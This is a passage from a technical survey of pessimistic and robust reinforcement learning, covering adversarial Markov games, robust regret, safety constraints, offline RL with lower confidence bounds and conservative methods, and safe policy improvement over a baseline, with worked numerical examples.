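up to logarithmic factors, with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes. The dependence on the number of states is worse than before. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*, or 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

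The two bounds also use different benchmarks, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. Appel and Kosoy's opponent can respond to the agent's current action, while Tian and colleagues' opponent moves at the same time as the agent. In the earlier example of a prize behind one of two doors, the agent can guarantee 0.5 per visit by tossing a coin if the prize is already in place when it chooses, but it can guarantee nothing if the opponent can move the prize afterwards. An agent could therefore have no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure and still earn less than 0.5 in the game with simultaneous moves.

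Liu and colleagues also propose a stricter benchmark for opponents that turn out to be harmless. They calculate the maximin value as if the opponent could use only the policies it actually played in each state. If the prize is behind the left door in every episode, the benchmark rises from 0.5 to 1. Their algorithm adapts automatically to how much the opponent changes. Its regret against this benchmark grows as √*K* when the opponent never changes its policy, and as *K* to the power ⅔ in the worst case.

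Outdated estimates made the worst case hard to improve. Suppose the agent visits a state *K* = 1,000,000 times. It loses nothing on the first 990,000 visits, then loses 1 on each of the last 10,000 because the opponent has changed its policy. The running average never exceeds 0.01. Over those last visits, the agent loses 10,000, but the losses it uses to plan earlier steps add up to at most 100. Forgetting old data sooner reduces the delay but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent starts afresh every *W* visits, it loses about *W* from the delay and about *K*/√*W* from relearning. Both are 10,000 at the best choice of *W*.

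*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm that avoids this tradeoff. The agent keeps a large collection of tables, each of which predicts the future loss from every state. It learns from whole episodes which tables to trust, and in each state it mixes the actions that go with them. Always following the table with the lowest predicted loss, a form of optimism, would remove the errors caused by inconsistent predictions, but it could make learning very noisy because the agent might rely on tables to which it gives almost no weight. The algorithm therefore chooses the mixture that best balances these two problems under the worst possible transitions.

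Its regret is of order *H*^(3/2)*S*√(*AK*) against any opponent, even by the stricter benchmark. The method is far from practical, because the number of tables can reach (*HK* + 1)^*S*, which is about 10⁴⁰ for ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and it remains open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √*K* regret in the game with simultaneous moves.

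### Training in one environment for another

Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and then use it in a physical environment that behaves somewhat differently. The robot gathers all its data in the simulator, called the *nominal environment*, but needs a policy that works for every environment in an ambiguity set around it. *ORVIT* (2025) measures robust regret by summing, over the training episodes, the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the agent's policy. The agent can therefore have high regret because of a state it has never visited.

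Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a warehouse. In the simulator it slips into a ditch once in a million trips, but the ambiguity set allows this probability to rise by 0.1. One of its two possible moves in the ditch gets it out and still earns the 1, and the other earns nothing. A policy with the right move guarantees 1, and a policy with the wrong move guarantees about 0.9. On average, the robot makes a million training trips before it first slips into the ditch. Until then it can only guess which move is right, so its robust regret averages 0.05 per trip, or about 50,000 in all.

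Optimism doesn't help here, because even if the robot gives the ditch a large exploration bonus, no action in the simulator takes it there more often. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, call this an *information deficit* and prove that every algorithm does badly on some problems of this kind. In their construction, a decisive state is exponentially rare in training but common in the worst case, and regret is at least of order 2^*A*√*K* for *A* actions.

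An agent that faces the adversary directly doesn't have this problem. If the adversary sends the robot into the ditch, the robot learns which move works there; otherwise, its ignorance does no harm. This is why Appel and Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on how rare a state is. RH-UCRL can also find the ditch, because it directs the adversary and can steer the robot there.

He and colleagues measure the difficulty with the *supremal visitation ratio*. For each policy and state, they divide the probability of being in the state under the worst-case dynamics by the probability under the nominal dynamics, and take the largest result. In the warehouse it is about 100,000. Their algorithm, ORBIT, adds an optimistic bonus to the robust Bellman update, and its regret grows with the square root of the product of this ratio and the number of episodes. They also prove a lower bound that grows in the same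 way. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the ratio, so the warehouse robot needs about 100,000 times as many as it would if the ratio were 1.

Earlier work avoided the information deficit by assuming *fail-states*, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. If neither move gets the robot out of the ditch, it has nothing to learn there. For total-variation sets, the worst case moves probability towards the fail-states and makes no other state more likely, so other states that are rare in training stay rare. Fail-states are traps, which ruin the usual guarantees for exploration, but they make this problem easier. The total-variation argument fails for Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared sets, because their worst case can also raise the probability of other poor states where the agent's choice still matters.

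Small experiments fit the theory. In a problem with six states and ten actions, the learned policy fell further behind the best robust policy as He and colleagues made one state rarer in training. In another problem, an ordinary policy's return dropped sharply as the change in dynamics grew, and all the robust policies beat it once the size of the change exceeded 0.6. The robust policies also did better in most tests on Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes.

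Other researchers have extended robust learning to problems with too many states to list. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves regret of order √*K* when values are linear in a fixed number of known features. It measures how hard exploration is by the robust BE dimension, which depends on the possible errors in the agent's value estimates at the states its policies visit. He and colleagues' result applies to every algorithm, so a bound of this kind can be small only for problems that exclude cases like the warehouse robot's.

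### Adding a safety constraint

RH-UCRL optimises only reward, so its agent does not avoid harm that the reward leaves out. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds a safety score and requires it to stay at or above a threshold *b*, whatever the adversary does. The paper's example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may respond by blocking it or speeding up.

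The usual method for constrained problems adds a weighted safety score to the reward and then solves an ordinary problem. This fails here because the adversary that most reduces reward may not be the one that most reduces safety. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 4 and a safety score of 10 against one disturbance, and a reward of 10 and a safety score of 5 against another, while the required safety score *b* is 6. An adversary that minimises the unweighted sum picks the first disturbance (14 against 15), which hides the violation under the second. With a weight of 30 on safety, the adversary picks the second, but the agent will now give up up to 30 units of reward for one unit of safety it doesn't need.

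The new algorithm, RHC-UCRL, penalises only the shortfall in safety:

$$
\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[\,J_{\text{reward}}(\pi,\bar\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(b - J_{\text{safety}}(\pi,\bar\pi),\,0\big)\Big]
$$

With λ = 30, the two disturbances give 4 and −20, so the adversary picks the one that causes the violation. The agent gets no credit for safety above the threshold. As in RH-UCRL, the agent plans with optimistic estimates and the adversary with pessimistic ones.

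Ganguly and colleagues compared the two algorithms on two simple control tasks with an adversary. The first was to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the centre. RHC-UCRL kept its cost below the limit and earned slightly more reward than RH-UCRL, which persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. The second was to keep a pendulum upright, with a cost whenever it dropped too low. RH-UCRL earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range, while RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL has no information about the cost, so these tests show that the penalty works but not how RHC-UCRL compares with other safe methods.

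The guarantee for RHC-UCRL allows violations during learning. Its agent uses the optimistic estimate for safety as well as for reward, so it may try a policy that is safe only under favourable dynamics. Under conditions like those for RH-UCRL, Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the robust regret and the total shortfall in safety grow more slowly than the number of episodes. They measure the shortfall against the adversary that the algorithm plays in each episode, and a very safe episode can't cancel out an unsafe one. If the total grows as 10√*T*, the average shortfall drops from 1 over the first 100 episodes to 0.1 over the first 10,000, but the total rises from 100 to 1,000. Ganguly and colleagues leave reducing the violation bound to zero for future work.

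## Pessimism across models: learning from a fixed dataset

When training ends, RH-UCRL stops exploring and returns the policy with the best pessimistic estimate. *Offline* (or batch) reinforcement learning consists of only that last step. The agent gets a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and must choose a policy without trying any actions itself. The usual reason for working this way is that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build, and an agent that experimented on real people could harm them (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

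Optimism loses its justification when the dataset is fixed. An online agent that overrates an action discovers the mistake by trying it, but an offline agent keeps using the action because no new data arrive to correct the mistake.

### The winner's curse

Even an agent that adds no bonus to its estimates ends up optimistic. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 tries of action A, which gave a reward of 1 on 60% of them and 0 on the rest. It also contains two tries of each of fifty other actions, whose true chance of giving a reward of 1 is only 30%. Each of the fifty has a 9% chance of giving that reward both times, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or 99%. A greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest average reward, then expects 1 per round but gets 0.3 on average, when action A would have given it about 0.6.

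Each of the fifty averages is unbiased, but taking the maximum introduces an error because the highest average probably belongs to an action that had unusually good luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes it as a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors in the estimates, since both depend on the same data. A fresh dataset would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value, but the agent would already have made a bad choice.

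More options make the problem worse. If every action is really worth 0 and the agent observes each once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of two observations averages about 0.6 and the highest of fifty about 2.2.

In sequential tasks the error also spreads, because dynamic programming passes inflated values back to earlier states. One lucky record can attract the agent from ten steps away. (The same effect leads designers of deep reinforcement learning to train two value estimators and use the lower estimate, and it troubles language models that maximise a learned reward.)

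### Lower confidence bounds

The remedy is to subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a rule that picks the arm with the highest *lower confidence bound* (LCB):

$$
\hat a \in \arg\max_a \big[\hat r(a) - b(a)\big], \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\,n_a}}
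$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward of action *a*, $n_a$ is its number of records, *K* is the number of actions and δ is the permitted failure probability. With 51 actions and δ = 5%, the penalty for action A is 0.06, which leaves 0.54. The penalty for an action with two records is 1.38, so even a perfect average reward of 1 leaves −0.38, and the agent picks A.

This is pessimism across models, because the lower bound is the arm's mean under the worst hypothesis in the confidence set. Each hypothesis specifies exact odds, so min-min and min-max both equal this lower bound.

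The guarantee takes one line. Let *a*\* be the best arm and *r*(*a*) an arm's true mean. If every average is within its penalty of the true mean,

$$
r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] \;\le\; r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] \;\le\; 2\,b(a^*)
$$

For UCB, the limit was twice the bonus for the arm the agent pulls, which shrinks as the agent keeps pulling that arm. Here the limit is twice the penalty for the best arm, so it depends on how often the data collector tried that arm. In the example, the limit is 0.12.

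If the best arm supplies one record in *C*, the pessimistic rule's expected loss with *N* records is of order √(*C*/*N*), up to a logarithmic factor. The greedy rule has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit on which the greedy rule loses nearly 0.3 on average, even though the best arm is expected to supply more than 90% of the records.

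With data that good, an agent could also imitate by picking the arm that was tried most often. If each of 100 records has a two-thirds chance of coming from the best arm, the expected loss from imitating is below 0.003. The LCB rule improves much more slowly as such data accumulate, and no single setting of its penalty is optimal for both favourable and less favourable data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this weakness is specific to plain bandits. When the agent faces two or more situations and chooses an arm in each, LCB comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate at every level of coverage.

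LCB can also improve on the behavior recorded in the data. If we add an action with 300 tries and an average of 0.75, its lower bound is 0.64 and the agent switches to it, while an imitator would stay with A.

### From covering every policy to covering one

In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) made the Bellman update more conservative and could then find an approximately best policy among those that stay within the data. Jin and colleagues dropped the restriction to such policies. Their *pessimistic value iteration* (PEVI) starts at the last step of a task and works backwards, treating every state and action as follows:

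1. Estimate the reward plus the value of the next state from the data.
2. Subtract a penalty at least as large as the likely error in that estimate.
3. Replace a negative result with zero, and cap the result at the highest reward still possible.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, which becomes the state's value.

The penalty is the exploration bonus of an optimistic algorithm with its sign flipped. With high probability, the policy's loss is at most

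$$
2\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} b_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]
$$

where the expectation follows the path of the best policy π\*. As an illustration, take a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 10/√*n* for an action with *n* records. If every step on the best path has 40,000 records, the penalties are 0.05 each and the loss is at most 1, out of a possible total of 10. If one of the steps has only 100 records, the limit rises to 2.9. Records of actions off the best path don't appear in the bound at all, so the agent loses nothing in the guarantee if they are scarce.

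Without pessimism, the standard guarantees need data on every policy the agent might choose. For each state and action, Jiang and Xie divide how often a policy visits the pair by how often the dataset does, and they measure coverage by the largest such ratio. The older bounds depend on the largest ratio over all policies. In a task that branches in two at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, so in any dataset some path gets at most a millionth of the data. A pessimistic algorithm's bound depends only on the ratio for the policy it is compared with. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same proof works for any policy they do cover. This guarantee is weaker than one of never doing worse than an existing policy, which needs separate methods.

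These proofs do not strictly apply to neural networks. PEVI needs a reliable error margin for every state and action, which is hard to obtain beyond linear models. Many practical methods instead penalise the agent for choosing actions more often than the policy that collected the data did. Jiang and Xie warn that the usual penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of choosing an action, is weak. A policy that doubles the probability of its preferred action at each of 20 steps makes the resulting path about a million times as likely as it was in the data, but the penalty is only 0.69 per step.

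### Is pessimism necessary?

The theory so far might suggest that pessimism is simply the right rule for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this depends on how one defines "right". They studied rules that give each arm the index

$$
\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}}
$$

and pick the highest. A negative α gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives UCB. Every choice of α from full pessimism to full optimism has nearly the same worst-case loss, and no rule can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

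An example with two arms shows why. The first arm has 10,000 records and the second has four, and both average 0.5. A pessimistic agent chooses the first arm and loses 0.3 in expected reward if the second arm's true mean is 0.8, while an optimistic agent chooses the second and loses the same amount if its true mean is 0.2. Neither agent can tell from the data whether the second arm's true mean is high or low.

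This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix how often each arm appears in the data and let any arm be the best, including the one with the fewest records. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm appears reasonably often, and on those problems the greedy rule can fail badly while LCB cannot. Which result applies therefore depends mostly on where the data come from. Doctors and drivers usually try to choose well, so their records tend to contain good actions, but data from a broken controller may not.

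Comparing rules problem by problem doesn't identify a best one in general either. For online bandits, researchers can ask for an algorithm that is close to the best possible on every problem, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can meet this standard. For any rule, there are problems on which some other rule with a good worst case does better by a factor that grows without limit as the data accumulate.

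They offer two reasons to prefer LCB anyway. First, LCB depends less on luck in which arms the data cover. It does well if the data cover one good arm well, whereas UCB needs good coverage of all the arms worse than some good one. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the others have one record each. There are 252 possible selections, and the upper bound on LCB's loss is lower than UCB's in at least 251 of them. In simulations, which measured actual losses, LCB and UCB each did best on half the problems with two arms. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which LCB was the best of the three rules quickly approached 100%.

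The other reason comes from a different measure of performance. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when you already know which arm is best. By this measure, LCB is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while UCB and the greedy rule can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure discounts losses when the best arm has few records, which is when LCB does badly. It shows what pessimism is good at, but it gives little reason to choose pessimism if you care most about finding good actions that rarely appear in the data.

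A cautious agent could also aim for low worst-case regret instead of high worst-case reward. If arm 1 is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.3 and 0.9, LCB picks arm 1. But both arms have a worst-case regret of 0.4, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them halves it to 0.2. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that maximising guaranteed reward and minimising regret can lead to different choices from the same intervals.

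### Conservative algorithms and a Bayesian alternative

Three methods from 2020 made pessimism the standard approach in deep offline learning. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a network to predict the long-run value of each action, and adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. MOPO learns a model of the environment and plans with the reward minus a multiple of the model's uncertainty, which is SOMBRL's formula with the sign reversed. MOReL labels each state-action pair as known or unknown, and its planner assumes that every unknown pair leads to a very low-reward state that the agent can never leave.

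Later methods refined these ideas. D4RL, the most widely used offline benchmark, scores methods on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. On twelve of its simulated walking and running tasks, CQL averages 61.6, MOPO 70.3, and VIPO, the best recent conservative method, 83.6.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tried to drop the penalty. Their agent, NEUBAY, averages over plausible models instead of assuming the worst one. It also uses the history of the episode so far, which lets it keep adapting after deployment.

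They illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit whose dataset covers only one arm. The known arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the agent then plays 100 rounds. With a large enough penalty, a conservative agent never tries the unknown arm. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly and keeps whichever arm seems better. If the unknown arm gives a reward 10% of the time, trying it ten times reduces the total reward by 4 on average. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, switching to it can increase the total by nearly 40.

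The usual argument for offline pessimism assumes that mistakes are permanent, but an agent that can adapt during the episode can recover from some of them. Exploration then has some value again, as long as a bad first try does no lasting harm.

Removing the penalty brings back the winner's curse, which Ni and colleagues controlled in an unexpected way, by training the agent on long imagined episodes. In each episode, the model predicts rewards for a number of steps, and the agent's own value estimate stands in for all later rewards. The value estimate is most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight when used after five steps, but only 8% after 256. Long episodes therefore rely mostly on predicted rewards, which tend to be less biased.

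Model errors accumulate over long imagined episodes, so NEUBAY stops an episode when its 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Its episodes often last between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, episodes ended much sooner and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. NEUBAY is still somewhat cautious, because it uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust its model, even though it doesn't subtract uncertainty from the reward.

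| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The best conservative method still scores higher overall on every benchmark, although the gap on the first is small. The results also depend on the quality and coverage of the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

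One would expect a penalty to help on narrow data, and sometimes it does. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset of a hopping robot. In the ant maze, however, every penalty that Ni and colleagues tried lowered the score, so a lack of pessimism doesn't explain the poor result there. They suggest that the maze is hard to model and that its rare rewards make exploration difficult. Averaged over the twelve D4RL tasks, small penalties made almost no difference and the largest lowered the score to 57.4.

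Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately broad data when the agent may adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. A caveat to the whole comparison is that they followed common practice and tuned their method by its performance in the true environment, which a hospital with only old records couldn't do.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

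Pessimism can do much more than correct overestimates. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with the true reward deliberately replaced by zero, random numbers, or its negative. On many datasets, these agents still performed well. In a simulated hopping robot task, they often moved faster and stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases they beat agents trained on the correct reward.

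They explain that a pessimistic agent expects the worst wherever it has no data, so it has a reason to stay near the data for as long as possible. If the reward is zero everywhere and the agent assumes −1 for each step without data, a recorded path that ends after 20 of 100 steps is worth −80 to the agent, and one that lasts all 100 steps is worth 0. The agent therefore prefers the longer path, even though both earn zero reward.

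Whether that preference leads to good behaviour depends on which paths in the data are long. When the hopping robot falls, the recording stops, so the long recordings show good hopping. Li and colleagues also built a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. They cut short every recording that touched lava and let the agent stay at the key forever after reaching it. PEVI reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed, because a familiar action can still lead to a place where the recordings stop.

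A dataset from an expert has a similar effect for another reason. The only way to stay near such data is to do what the expert did. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are biased in the right direction.

The effect disappears when the data lack such a bias. All recordings of the half-cheetah, a running robot, last exactly 1,000 steps, whether it runs well or badly. Outside the expert dataset, half-cheetah agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents with the true reward on datasets that mix many policies, where an agent can stay near the data in many ways, some of them bad. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a faulty reward, even though the usual advice is to collect data as broadly as possible.

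The effect also depends on the algorithm. It was most reliable with ATAC and PSPI, two provably pessimistic methods, while CQL failed almost completely on most datasets from a walking robot when trained with wrong rewards.

Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states, whatever its reward. They tested this on a safety benchmark by deleting every step that incurred a safety cost and running ordinary offline algorithms on the remaining data. The results, which they describe as preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialised methods, except that safety costs stayed high on tasks that involve moving in a circle.

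This safety depends on someone knowing which states are unsafe and deleting them. A bias in the wrong direction can also cause failure even when the reward is correct. For example, if the recordings of successful deliveries stopped early and nothing marked them as complete, the preference for long paths would favour robots that never deliver.

The finding also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. In the dataset where a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. Part of that gain may therefore come from staying near the data instead of from better estimates of reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to separate the two effects.

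### Double pessimism

An offline agent may also account for possible changes in the environment after the data was collected. The data is too limited to determine the original probabilities exactly, and an ambiguity set describes how those probabilities may change. *Double pessimism* assumes the worst about both, which is the min-min rule.

The combination can reverse a choice that either kind of pessimism would make alone. Action A again has 1,000 tries and an average of 0.6, and its success rate may fall by 0.1 after deployment. Action D has 100 tries and an average of 0.8, and its success rate may fall by 0.25. With the same penalty formula as before, the values are:

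| What the agent allows for | Value of A | Value of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data only | 0.54 | 0.61 | D |
| Changed odds only | 0.50 | 0.55 | D |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.36 | A |

If D kept its average as more data came in, the doubly pessimistic agent would switch to it after about 300 tries, but no amount of data would raise D's value above 0.55.

The two deductions should cover different sources of uncertainty. If the 0.25 for D already accounted for sampling error, as some ambiguity sets do, subtracting the penalty as well would count that error twice.

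In a sequential task, the agent can subtract the penalty from the estimated reward in the robust Bellman update. The penalty must account for errors in the estimated transition probabilities as well as in the reward. The argument for LCB also applies here, but the data must cover both the states that a good policy usually visits and those it would reach if the transition probabilities changed for the worse.

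The warehouse robot from the previous section shows how demanding that is. A log of a million ordinary trips contains about one slip into the ditch, so a doubly pessimistic robot treats the ditch as worthless. It values the crossing at about 0.9 and would prefer another job with a certain reward of 0.95, although a robot that knows the right way out of the ditch is certain to get 1 by crossing. Deliberately testing each of the two moves in the ditch fifty times would raise the value the robot can guarantee from crossing to about 0.98, and it would then cross.

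## Conservative policy improvement: never doing worse than before

The offline methods in the previous section evaluate a policy by the lowest reward it could earn. But a hospital or company that already has a working policy, called the *baseline policy*, often wants assurance that a new policy will do no worse than the baseline.

This changes what the agent is pessimistic about. It looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement. If $J_h(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under hypothesis *h*, and $\pi_b$ is the baseline, the rule is

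$$
\max_{\pi}\; \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\; \big[J_h(\pi) - J_h(\pi_b)\big]
$$

The agent can always keep the baseline, for which the difference is zero. The policy it chooses therefore can't be worse than the baseline, as long as the confidence set contains the true hypothesis.

### Comparing two policies in the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) proposed this rule in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* and showed why it helps with an example of a two-step task. The new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first step. Both policies take the same action in the second step, which yields either 10 or −10, and the data don't show which.

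| | Second step yields 10 | Second step yields −10 |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 under both hypotheses. But a common test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case. The test rejects this one because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10. It would also reject the baseline compared with itself, since the baseline's worst case is −10.

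The test can reject a better policy even when the baseline's value is known. Suppose the company knows from long experience that the baseline earns 10. The second step must then yield 10, so the new policy earns 11. A planner that takes the new policy's worst case separately still compares −9 with 10 and rejects it.

The better comparison is harder to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst case for one fixed policy, because the same transition probabilities affect the returns of both the policy and the baseline. Their approximate algorithm assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's actions. This makes the baseline's value a constant and reduces the problem to an ordinary robust Markov decision process.

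In 40 simulated runs of customers using a website, this algorithm improved on the baseline on average, even with little data. Simply trusting the estimated model could give a much worse policy than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most tests of trading stored energy, although those results are averages of only five runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) objects to the assumption about the baseline's actions. If the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the algorithm assumes that the model is right everywhere and is no longer cautious.

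### Small steps away from the current policy

An agent can also limit its losses by changing its policy gradually. A greedy update switches to whichever action looks best in every state, and small errors in the value estimates can make the new policy much worse. With γ = 0.9 and values on a scale from 0 to 1, estimates that are off by 0.05 can make the policy worse by as much as 0.9.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which mixes the current policy π with a candidate π′:

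$$
\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'
$$

At each step the agent follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The *policy advantage* 𝔸 measures how much better the candidate's actions are, on average, in the states that the old policy visits. For small α, the gain is proportional to α𝔸. The danger is that one new action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the candidate then chooses badly. That takes at least two departures from the old policy, so for small α the damage grows only with α². The exact bound is

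$$
\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)
$$

where ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of the candidate in any single state.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting α to (1 − γ)𝔸/4 guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8. With γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the agent follows the candidate on one step in 400, and the guaranteed gain is only 0.00125. The algorithm stops when it can no longer find a candidate with a large enough advantage.

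Kakade and Langford let the agent restart from a wide spread of states so that it learns about those it would rarely reach. The guarantee that every update improves value applies only to the average over these restart states, so performance from the ordinary starting point can still fall.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any change of policy. They measure the change by the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and subtract a penalty proportional to it. With γ = 0.99, the penalty per unit of divergence is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which permits only tiny steps. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, and then limited only its average over states. (Designers also use KL penalties to keep language models close to a reference model.)

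These larger steps usually improve the policy in practice, but improvement is no longer guaranteed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a limit on how much one such step can reduce performance, and this limit depends on the permitted divergence. The original guarantee has also been hard to extend to large problems. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), there was still no version of conservative policy iteration that works with approximate value functions and keeps its guarantee at every step.

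### Testing a policy on old data

Kakade and Langford's agent can try actions in the environment, whereas *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses recorded data. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

The method relies on *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded episode a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This requires no model of the environment, but Jiang and Xie explain that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random for ten steps, and the new one always takes the first. Only one episode in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of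 1,024 while the rest get zero. If the new policy instead multiplies each action's probability by at most 1.1, no weight exceeds 2.6. The test is therefore most useful for short tasks or small changes to the policy.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A test that accepts or rejects a whole policy wastes improvements that are well supported in some states but not in others. Laroche and colleagues decide separately for each action in each state. Their method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), works as follows:

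1. Count how often each action appears in the data for each state.
2. If the count is below a threshold, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. Give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

A variant lets the agent reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. With a threshold of 10, the two versions might change a policy like this:

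| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80 | 0.7 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

If C's estimated value were 0.9, both versions would still take it only 20% of the time, so three lucky records couldn't make the agent choose C more often.

Laroche and colleagues tested both versions on a 5 × 5 grid in which a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets at random and measured the average score across all runs and across the worst 1%. Greedy learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data.

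The robust planner, which maximised its absolute worst case, did even worse. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. A method that penalises rarely tried actions matched the SPIBB variant's average, but only with a finely tuned penalty, and it had some disastrous runs on small datasets.

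In a harder test, a simulated helicopter had to navigate using a neural network trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Over 300 runs, ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8. The counts relied on a measure of distance between states that suited this task, and other tasks may need a different one.

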